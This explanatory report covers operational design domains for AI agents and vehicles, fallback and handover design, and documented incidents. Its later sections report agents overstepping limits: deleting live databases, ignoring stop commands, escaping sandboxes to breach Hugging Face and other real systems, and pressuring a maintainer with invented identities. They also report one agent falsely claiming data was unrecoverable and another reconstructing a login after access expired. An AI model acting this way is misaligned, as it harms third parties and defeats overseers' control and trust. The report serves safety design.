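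For text, one option is a *likelihood score*. A model trained on ordinary courier records assigns a probability to each word of a new record, and a low average probability triggers an alarm. This could detect records in an unfamiliar format. It would miss the depot scans, because "delivered" is as common a word as before and only its meaning has changed. It might also trigger a false alarm if a harmless new logo line appeared at the top of each record.

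Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an input can differ from the training data without the system having left its domain. Unfamiliarity is evidence of an exit, but whether one has occurred must be judged against the operational design domain.

A company can check some of the domain's conditions directly. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a self-parking car. It starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces the causes back to measurable conditions. Fog, for example, has five grades, the densest being visibility below 60 metres. As the car moves, its software measures these conditions and enters them in a *Bayesian network*, a model of how each variable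 changes the probability of others. The network combines them with evidence about the data and the detection model to give a confidence score.

Using simulations to adjust the domain's limits automatically can introduce errors. In one set of rules, speeds above 43.79 km/h are outside the domain under certain light, fog and sun conditions. Another rule for the same conditions puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if the rain is below a certain level. At 60 km/h in dry weather, both rules apply and contradict each other. A program could find such contradictions before anyone installed the rules.

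The refund agent's harness could similarly require that the courier's service is responding, the delivery record is less than an hour old, and the record's format has the expected version number. These checks would catch a failed service or an old record, but they would catch the depot scans only if the courier also changed the version number.

### Models as sensors

A model can assess conditions that no gauge measures. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether *vision-language models*, which process images and text, could recognise the driving conditions that define a domain. They collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, including road markings, signs and types of weather.

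The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised the main concept in 73% of cases, and GPT-4o did almost as well. Ünal and colleagues consider this too inaccurate for a sensor in a moving car, because the car might drive itself in conditions it had failed to recognise. They recommend using such models to audit routes in advance, when people can correct mistakes. Most of the pictures were taken in daylight and showed the concept clearly, so results might be worse with a camera on a dark, wet road, though newer models might do better.

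That test could not measure false alarms because each image had only one label. On Mapillary Vistas, a data set of street scenes with more common and easily recognised features, Gemini found 98% of the labelled features, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92%, and 18% of its detections were wrong. A false detection can make a car stop or hand over control unnecessarily, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

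The prompting method had a large effect. GPT-4o recognised 40% of the concepts when given a plain list of them all, and 73% when the researchers divided the work among five prompts, each for one field such as weather or signs, and added detailed reasoning instructions. Asking the model to re-examine its answers reduced the score to 36%. Asking it to identify the type of road first, and then only the concepts that fitted that type, reduced the score to 22%, because a wrong road type led to further mistakes.

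A shop might see similar effects if it asked a language model "Is this case within the refund agent's domain?" It could ask separately about the customer, the damage and the delivery record, and it should not let an early answer rule out later possibilities. But the driving experiment used images, so the shop would have to test these prompts on its own cases.

### Sequences, entries and exits

Some exits become visible only over several actions. According to Bensalem and colleagues, a 2025 system called Pro²Guard learns a *Markov chain* from an agent's past runs. In this model, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Pro²Guard can use the model to estimate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state from its current state.

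Suppose the maintenance agent opened the table of real orders in some earlier runs, then wrote to it in 20% of them, and half of those writes broke a rule. The next time the agent opened the table, the monitor would estimate a 10% risk of a rule violation before any damage occurred. The estimate would be poor in a new situation, because the chain relies on similar earlier runs.

The conditions for starting a task can also differ from those for continuing it. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) defines a domain by *entry*, *invariant* and *exit* conditions, each with a required level of confidence. Entry conditions must hold before the system begins, invariants must hold throughout, and exit conditions specify when the system's authority ends and who takes over.

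In one example, a car has a mode in which it may choose between saving time, reducing emissions and helping traffic to flow. It may enter this mode only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds, and it may stay in the mode as long as it does not plan to leave within 30 seconds. The 30-second difference prevents the car from leaving the mode almost immediately after entering it. The car transfers control if it is at least 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds. It asks the driver for a decision if it is 85% confident that the journey will take over 20% longer.

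Similarly, the refund agent could accept a new complaint only if staff will be on duty for at least another 30 minutes, and hand over any unfinished complaint ten minutes before they leave.

The required confidence should depend on the costs of the two possible errors. If a missed exit costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, and the system must decide immediately, it should raise the alarm when the probability of an exit exceeds

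$$\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

By this formula, a 70% threshold makes sense only if a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a missed exit. The threshold should be much lower for a dangerous exit. A higher threshold could be reasonable if the car has time to wait for more evidence.

The confidence thresholds can also leave a gap. Suppose a system must be 90% sure that its conditions hold, and must be 70% sure that it has left the domain before it hands over. If it is 80% sure that the conditions hold, it fails the first requirement but hasn't reached the threshold for handing over. Designers must decide in advance what the system does between the two thresholds.

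### Changed deployments

When the shop approves the agent, it can compute *hashes* of the system prompt, the harness, the rules and the tool descriptions. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string. At the start of each session, the harness can recompute the hashes and compare them with the approved ones.

A different hash shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash, and so does adding permission to cancel orders. The shop would still need a list of important changes, such as those that void an Agent Reliability Profile. It would also have to leave the agent's own notes out of the hash, because they change all the time, and monitor them in another way.

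The shop also cannot calculate a hash of something it doesn't hold. A supplier might replace the model without changing its name, or a courier might change what its service does while leaving the description alone. To detect this, the shop can regularly send a fixed set of test requests and compare the results with earlier ones. Suppose the approved version passed all of them, and the new version fails each one independently with probability 5%. With 60 requests, the chance of at least one failure is

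$$1-0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

If the new version failed only 1% of the time, the same set would have a 45% chance of revealing the problem. It would not detect failures in situations that the test requests left out. An agent's answers may also vary when the model hasn't changed, so the shop should run the set several times before approval to learn how often the unchanged agent fails.

Gradual changes may first show up as minor violations. Agent Behavioral Contracts, a 2026 framework cited by Bensalem and colleagues, detected between 5.2 and 6.8 minor violations per session that systems without such contracts missed. An increase in that number could prompt a review before a serious breach.

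Bensalem and colleagues say that even if the new model passes, a company can keep only the structure of its checks and must re-estimate their success rates from new runs. Standard statistical methods assume independent observations, but each step an agent takes depends on what came before. No established method yet combines such estimates for a whole system.

### Are three layers of checks necessary?

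Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can keep an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. In their example, a carer tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock and bring water if needed.

The *user layer* checks the robot's plan against the carer's intent, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The *operational layer* checks the plan against current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is in progress, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The *functional layer* monitors the robot's movement and stops it when a resident steps into its path.

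The operational layer contains the operational design domain, for which they list five dimensions. The last column applies them to the refund agent.

| Dimension | Examples for the robot | Refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Geometry, obstacles | Order and payment systems are running |
| Perceptual | Working sensors, visibility | Delivery records are available and recent |
| Contextual | Time of day, occupancy | Staff are on duty |
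| Governance | Authorisation, policy zones | The shop has authorised refunds in this country |
| Social or normative | Restricted roles, privacy | The agent sees only this customer's data |

Each layer relies on the one before it. If the layers do their jobs with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, the probability that all three do so is

$$P(\text{all hold}) \ge \max(0,\; p_U+p_O+p_F-2)$$

If each probability is 0.99, each layer fails at most 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of the three fails is then at most 3%, so all three hold with probability at least 0.97, whether or not the failures are independent. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the bound is only 0.77.

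Another formula in the paper is wrong. It adds the probabilities that two layers fail together. The paper presents the result, 0.830 in the example, as a lower bound, but the exact value is 0.826. The formula effectively counts as safe the cases in which all three layers fail, so it gives an upper bound. A company that used it as a guarantee would overstate the safety of its system.

The 0.90 for the operational layer is also weakly supported. Bensalem and colleagues base it partly on the 12.24% from *OffTopicEval* and assume a purpose-built checker would do somewhat better. That figure concerns whether models refuse off-topic questions, so it is not evidence of how reliably a checker would notice a restricted room or an outdated delivery record.

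The proof that three layers are necessary depends on three requirements: the system must approve the intent before it observes the world, check the environment after observing it, and check the execution as it happens. It shows that merging two layers either breaks a requirement or recreates the separate stages inside one component.

For software agents, the requirement about intent is too strict. The refund agent may pay a customer only if the order is hers, and it has to read the records to find out. Bensalem and colleagues justify the requirement by pointing out that physical actions are often irreversible. But looking up an order changes nothing, so the shop can safely check authorisation between the lookup and the payment.

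The environment and execution checks can also happen together, as when the payment system checks the daily cap and pays in a single uninterrupted step. Bensalem and colleagues object to merging these layers because a robot's controller needs a stable verdict while it moves. A single refund has no comparable period in which the verdict must stay valid, but a long maintenance task does, so the shop would have to keep checking during the task.

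They could reply that a component which performs several checks in sequence still contains several layers, with hidden boundaries. Their claim would then be more about the order of the checks than the number of components. There could also be more than three layers. Their framework treats the model as fixed, so a check for a changed deployment would need a separate step before the first request arrives.

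The argument is sounder in claiming that a condition cannot be checked before the relevant information exists. The shop can verify who owns an order before paying, but it may not learn about the courier's depot scans until customers have started to complain.

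## What should an agent do when it reaches the boundary?

An agent that has left its domain can refuse, ask, narrow its permitted actions, hand over, stop, or undo what it has done. Any of these can do harm in the wrong circumstances. The rules for automated driving cover this choice in the most detail, because a car at motorway speed can't safely switch itself off.

### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

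The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, while a person stays available in the driver's seat. When such a system can't continue, it has to follow a fixed sequence:

1. It issues a *transition demand*, which asks the driver to take over. If it knows about the problem in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop the car before that point if the driver does nothing. If the problem is unexpected, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects it.
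2. It keeps driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the traffic or an obstacle requires it. After four seconds at most, the warnings escalate and include one the driver can feel.
3. If the driver still hasn't responded, it begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, at the earliest ten seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights, brakes at no more than about 4 m/s² and stops in the least risky place it can reach.
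4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The car may not move again without manual input.

After a severe failure, the system may skip the wait and begin the manoeuvre immediately.

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the wait and the braking together take the car more than half a kilometre:

$$36.1 \times 10 + \frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 361 + 163 = 524 \text{ metres}$$

If the lane markings disappear without warning, the car has to cover much of that distance outside its domain. Its fallback therefore has to work beyond the boundary, at least for a short time, and engineers have to test it there.

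### When the fallback does harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next nine seconds from two investigation reports. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition.

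The car stopped there only because her trapped body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure, although a mapping error contributed to the decision to move. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait for remote staff and not move until it is clear where every pedestrian is. He suspects that Cruise's designers wanted cars to clear the road quickly because the city had criticised the company for stranded cars that blocked traffic.

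Some stranded Waymo cars added to congestion in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure darkened traffic lights across almost a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask Waymo for confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them. Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

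The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports from a March 2026 hearing that people had to retrieve at least 63 of the Waymo robotaxis by hand. At least three obstructed emergency services. The cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power failure. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the city's whole Waymo fleet at about 1,000, so the larger figure may count stops instead of cars.

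Staying put would have been right for Cruise's car but was wrong for many of Waymo's. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that stopping does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In an earlier simulation, some of the same researchers found that a remotely driven car could endanger a vehicle behind it by braking in a straight line after losing its connection.

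Regulators may not learn of every unsafe stop. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, number 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It requires manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). However, according to an SAE note on the draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would not have to report a successful stop in an unsafe place.

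### Six responses for an agent

The table gives the condition under which each response suits an agent, with examples from the online shop.

| Response | Right when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The request is outside the domain and work has not begun | A customer asks the refund agent about her child's fever |
| Ask | One missing fact would settle the matter, and waiting does no harm | A manager says "delete the old test orders" without saying which |
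| Narrow the permitted actions | The failed condition affects only some actions | Delivery records are unavailable, so the agent answers questions but pays no refunds |
| Hand over | The case needs authority or judgement the agent lacks, and someone can respond in time | The shop owes a customer £60, which is above the agent's cap |
| Stop | Continuing could do harm, and the current state can last until someone arrives | The order database begins to return contradictory totals |
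| Undo | The agent can reverse the change, and nobody has relied on it yet | The agent has edited the wrong file on its own branch |

An agent can narrow its operation by degrees. Bensalem and colleagues describe an "autonomy envelope" with three settings: the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and the longest stretch of work before a checkpoint. When conditions get worse, the settings may only become stricter. For example, if the courier's records were out of date, the refund agent might keep replying to customers but need approval for each payment.

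### A database migration interrupted halfway

Suppose the maintenance agent has to split the delivery addresses on 100,000 orders into street, town and postcode. Each address is a single line of text. The agent works in batches of 1,000, and each batch is a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all.

The agent's domain covers only British addresses. It has completed 60 batches and 400 orders of the 61st when it finds an address in Lyon. At midnight the agent saved a copy of the database, called a *snapshot*, and the shop has taken 150 new orders since then.

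The harness could stop the agent at once by ending its program. The database would then discard the 400 unfinished changes, so no order would have half an address. But 60,000 orders would be in the new format and 40,000 in the old one, and a shipping program that could read only one format would fail on orders in the other. If the harness paused the agent instead, the transaction might stay open and lock the 400 orders, preventing customers from changing them, much as a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks other cars.

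The agent could finish the current transaction first. This would be sensible if it had reached a time or spending limit, because the remaining 600 changes would be as safe as the previous 400. In this case, however, finishing would require it to process the address it isn't designed to handle. It should cancel the batch instead, but the database would still contain two formats.

Restoring the snapshot would return every address to its original form, but it would also erase the 150 new orders. The payment company would still have charged those customers, so the shop would have their money but no record of what they bought. Restoring a snapshot is a good remedy when only the agent has used the database since the snapshot was taken, or when the shop has a separate record of everything that happened after that point.

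The agent could also use *compensating actions*, which are new changes that cancel the effects of earlier ones and leave everything else alone. It would join the three fields back into one line on each of the 60,000 orders and keep the new orders. To do this reliably, it needs the original text, because the split may have lost a note such as "leave with neighbour". It must also check for later changes, because if a customer has corrected her address since the split, restoring the old line would send her parcel to the wrong house. Since the reversal could fail halfway, the agent must be able to repeat it without causing damage.

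A reversal on this scale is also risky because the agent would be making 60,000 changes just after one of its assumptions had turned out to be wrong. Cruise's car was in a similar position when it pulled over.

The shop can avoid most of this by planning the migration differently. The agent could add the new fields and keep the old line, and the shipping program could accept either format. The shop would have to update both the old line and the new fields whenever a customer edited an address, but the agent could stop after any batch without interrupting the shop's work. A developer could decide in the morning whether to include French addresses or reverse the migration.

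For this migration, the database is in a safe state if:

- no transaction is open and the agent holds no locks;
- the shop's programs can read every order, in either format;
- every order and correction that customers have made is still there;
- the agent can no longer write to the database, and no job it scheduled is still running;
- a log records the finished batches, the reason for stopping and any effects outside the database.

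These conditions must last until someone can deal with the problem. If the shipping program will fail at 6 a.m. and the developers arrive at 9, the state isn't safe. The shop can test all this on a copy of the database by interrupting the migration at random points, including during a reversal, and checking the list each time.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Suppose the agent has also emailed 200 customers asking them to check their addresses, and the shipping program has used the new fields to buy 40 postage labels. Restoring the database would not undo either action. The shop can send a second email, but the customers have already read the first. It can ask the courier for a refund, but this would be a new payment, which the courier may refuse to make. If the agent had leaked data, the shop could replace a password but not a customer's home address.

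The agent should therefore leave such actions until last. It could hold the emails in a queue until the migration has finished and passed its checks. In tests by Liu and colleagues, some agents got the order wrong by cancelling a flight before looking for a seat on the next one. Some tasks don't allow this order, though, because a later step may depend on a customer's reply or a completed payment.

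Rollback is most useful before any effect has left the agent's environment. Caper, for example, restores its sandbox if a model rejects the effects of a command. Wu and colleagues tested it on commands with hidden harmful functions, in an environment it could restore completely, and found that Caper allowed far less harm than a permission classifier. A database that customers are using is harder to restore, and rollback doesn't help if the model approves a harmful effect.

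### Handing over to a person

A handover requires someone who is ready to take over. Regulation 157 requires the car to check this continuously. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. It then warns the driver, and after 15 seconds without a response it must issue a transition demand. With the ten-second wait that follows, a driver who fell asleep just after the last sign could be asleep for 55 seconds before the manoeuvre began. The shop's agent could check similarly by asking the developer on call to acknowledge a message before it starts a migration, and again every hour.

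The person also needs the right information. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving again. Three minutes later, the car sent them a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. According to internal interview notes in the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, one remote operator saw the car "already pulling over to the side". Even so, Cruise's response team at first classified the crash as minor. The first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash.

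The car's fallback did much of the harm, and the first recordings did not show it. An agent's handover should therefore include what it did after it detected the exit, such as cancelling a batch or trying to reverse one. The developer also needs to know why the agent stopped, what remains unfinished, which effects are permanent and how long the current state will stay safe. To act on this information, the developer needs an account with permission to continue or reverse the work.

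Even well-informed staff may be too few to handle the cases an agent hands over. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car. Suppose the shop's staff can settle 20 complaints an hour and the refund agent normally hands over ten. If the courier's system fails and the agent hands over 100 an hour, the queue grows by 80 an hour. After two hours, a new customer has 160 people ahead of her and waits eight hours. The shop's average response time on ordinary days wouldn't predict this wait, because a single failure pushes many cases out of the domain at once.

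People also pay less attention when an agent is usually right. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts. That might be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless, but the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment also let through most of the planted dangerous commands.

### A tested stop or an unreliable person

Brettin and colleagues describe a car that asks a remote operator to guide it through roadworks. If the connection fails, the operator can't steer, and the car's own driving system is outside its domain. Since nobody can guarantee a mobile connection, they would allow remote driving only where a dedicated onboard system can bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. For an agent, the equivalent rule would permit only tasks that the harness can bring to a safe state even if nobody answers. Under that rule, the shop could allow the migration that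 keeps both formats, but not one that makes orders unreadable until it finishes.

A simple calculation shows why an automatic stop can be better than a person who is usually reliable. Let $p$ be the probability that someone responds correctly and in time, $C_h$ the cost when they do, $C_f$ the cost when they don't, and $C_s$ the cost of an automatic stop. The stop is cheaper on average if

$$C_s < pC_h + (1-p)C_f$$

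Suppose a stop costs the shop £200 in delayed orders, a prompt response from the developer costs £20, and a missed one costs £5,000. If the developer responds promptly 95% of the time, relying on them costs £269 on average, so the stop is cheaper. Relying on the developer would be cheaper only if they responded promptly more than 96% of the time.

But $C_s$ isn't fixed. Designers test an automatic fallback in the situations they can imagine, and Cruise staff described the pedestrian's movements as an "insane hypothetical". The technical investigators admitted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. In San Francisco's power failure, a pause that would have been trivial for one car on an ordinary day became disruptive because so many cars paused together.

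The shop can take account of both arguments by keeping the automatic response small. The harness can cancel the open transaction, withdraw the agent's permission to write and alert a developer, and none of these steps requires a diagnosis. Restoring a snapshot or reversing 60,000 changes requires a correct understanding of the situation, so a person should decide whether to do it unless the shop has tested the same case. This limited response doesn't work where inaction is dangerous. If an agent were adjusting the number of servers behind the shop's website during a sale, stopping the agent could bring the site down. The shop would need a simple conventional program to manage the servers until someone arrived.

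### When an agent treats a block as an obstacle

All these responses assume that the agent accepts the boundary. It may look for a way around it, as a Microsoft agent did when its access to a code repository expired and it reconstructed the login procedure. The same persistence is useful when a tool is merely broken. When coding agents lost their editing tools in Yu and Desell's experiment, they wrote scripts to edit files, which isn't a violation. If the harness returns "access denied" for both faults and prohibitions, the agent has to guess which one it has met.

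The harness can make the difference explicit by telling the agent that a rule forbids the action, that other routes to the same result are forbidden too, and whom to ask for an exception. It should also give the agent an explicit action for asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that having such an action is why one model asked for clarification more often in Codex than in another harness. The model may still not follow the message, so the shop also has to block the result itself, for example by removing the account's permission to delete real orders by any route.

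Repeated attempts need a limit as well. In the design by Bensalem and colleagues, a failed check sends the task back for a revised plan, which must pass the checks again. This helps an agent that has made an honest mistake, but it also gives a persistent one more chances. If each forbidden plan had an independent 1% chance of slipping through, 50 attempts would give about a 40% chance that at least one succeeded:

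$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.40$$

With three attempts, the chance would be about 3%. The harness could therefore suspend the session after a few blocked attempts at the same result and pass the log to a person.

Training might reduce attempts. If developers reward a model only for completed tasks, a justified stop earns no reward. They could instead train on pairs of tasks like those in *AgentAbstain*, where the agent gets credit only if it completes one task and declines the other. But that benchmark measures behaviour and hasn't shown that such training works. In the results on narrowing small models, fine-tuning worked much less well on new kinds of unwanted request than on familiar ones, so a model trained to stop at familiar blocks might still try to get round an unfamiliar one.

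## How did agents and chatbots go beyond their scope in documented cases?

Companies, courts and journalists documented these cases for different purposes, so their accounts emphasise different things. Four questions make the cases easier to compare: whether anyone stated the limit, whether anything outside the model enforced it, who noticed that the system had gone beyond it and how soon, and what happened next.

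### Three chatbots

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

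Fares were well within the chatbot's domain, so a filter for out-of-scope requests would have let Moffatt's question through. The chatbot went beyond its authority by promising a refund that the airline did not offer.

New York City's chatbot for business owners, launched in October 2023, also failed on questions it was meant to answer. In March 2024, the news site The Markup found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The city added stronger warnings but kept the chatbot online. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced that he would shut it down.

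In December 2023, a visitor told a chatbot run by a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with everything customers said, then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe. The chatbot accepted, but the dealer didn't sell him the car and took the chatbot offline. The chatbot had no tool for completing a sale, so its acceptance could only embarrass the dealer.

The Air Canada ruling concerned a company's own chatbot, but customers also use agents of their own. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Citi say customers who let an agent into their accounts accept responsibility for its mistakes.

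### Agents at work

The investor Jason Lemkin spent eight days in July 2025 building a prototype with Replit's coding agent. He wrote his most important limits for the agent in capital letters. On the ninth day, as Huang recounts, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives, invented 4,000 users and falsely told Lemkin that the data was unrecoverable. Replit then began to separate its customers' development databases from their live ones.

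PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had a similar loss in April 2026, when an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the company's live database despite rules against destructive actions. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent used a key that staff had created for another purpose but that also allowed deletion, and the backups were lost with the database. The rules were only written instructions and the key's permissions were too broad, so the model was the only safeguard against deletion. The hosting company later recovered the data.

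Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Huang reports that the agent's memory system dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she ended the program by hand. Futurism reports that the agent "nearly" wiped out her inbox, while The Blaze says it deleted everything.

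Yue noticed almost immediately that the agent had gone beyond its scope, but her stop commands failed because they were also written instructions. A reliable stop has to end the program or withdraw its access to the account.

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive data they had no permission to see. Meta told reporters that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question, but checking the answer before it was posted might have prevented the mistake.

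Mint reports that in September 2026 Meta's consumer agent, Muse, accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, then gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb had expected it to ask first, but later realised that he had chosen "Always" on a permission prompt. Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls and promised to make the prompt clearer.

Muse stayed within the scope set by the software's settings, but it arguably exceeded what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. Robb had not stated his limit or set it in the software, so neither the model nor the permission system could apply it.

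### OpenAI's research agents

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending entered non-public parts of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It also reached three other government systems, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. OpenAI said the model had trouble finding the information and then acted without permission. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, other personal information or credentials. The Australian government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it, and the case has added to pressure from a parliamentary inquiry.

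The portal's own access controls marked the boundary. OpenAI didn't set them and could not have listed every such control in advance, so an agent that browses other people's websites needs a general rule to stop when a site blocks its access.

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, was more serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents taking a difficult security test in an environment that engineers had isolated from the internet. The agents reached the internet, communicated with agents they should have worked separately from, took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and entered Hugging Face's live systems.

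OpenAI had enforced these limits in software, but the agents got past them by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the intrusion was probably unauthorised and then continued, while others refused to take part.

An OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access in late May. In early July, agent activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the service without recognising the wider problem. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents the next day.

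OpenAI wasn't running its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it improved them using what it learned from the incident, so the earlier version might not have done so. In a later experiment, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the model with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt.

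OpenAI paused some training and now requires this monitoring for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In August, several US states requested the company's records in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). A non-profit group has sued OpenAI, which says the case has no merit. Several US banks have since restricted what their agents can access and how long the agents can run, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026).

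### Anthropic's three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look, so the company was relying on network isolation that wasn't in place.

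The most serious incident exposed several hundred rows of one organisation's live data. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the incidents.

Each incident involved a different model. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real but concluded again that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real, but it had already broken in.

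In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A later assessment put more of the blame on the models. Anthropic identified "biased reasoning", a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The false prompt explains why the models started attacking real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 continued.

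### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also left the internet open in a security test, but deliberately, to measure the models' full abilities and let them download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

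AISI had not told the agents to avoid such actions because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. Even without an explicit prohibition, the agents exceeded their scope, because no reasonable person would take an instruction to solve a puzzle on a simulated network as permission to deceive a stranger.

The activity began on 25 July 2026. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

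### Tasks with no permitted way to finish

Several of these tests gave agents a task they could not complete within the rules. The test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to complete within its scope.

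In a fourth Anthropic incident, from January 2026, the model accidentally disabled its own target and then tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from quitting, according to SecurityWeek. It then entered a third party's system and read one person's private information.

In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the institute that owns the benchmark. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of the case, reports that Epoch opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours the agents had sent 487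 messages but had also tried more than 200 times to reach restricted grading records.

Giving agents someone to contact was therefore not enough to keep them within scope when their instructions forbade them to stop. Some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so being given an impossible task doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

### Disclosures since October 2026

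On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit using forms. The company had in effect made Shakeri's permissive assumption that anything not on the list was allowed.

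The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had not noticed it, because their system had marked it as spam.

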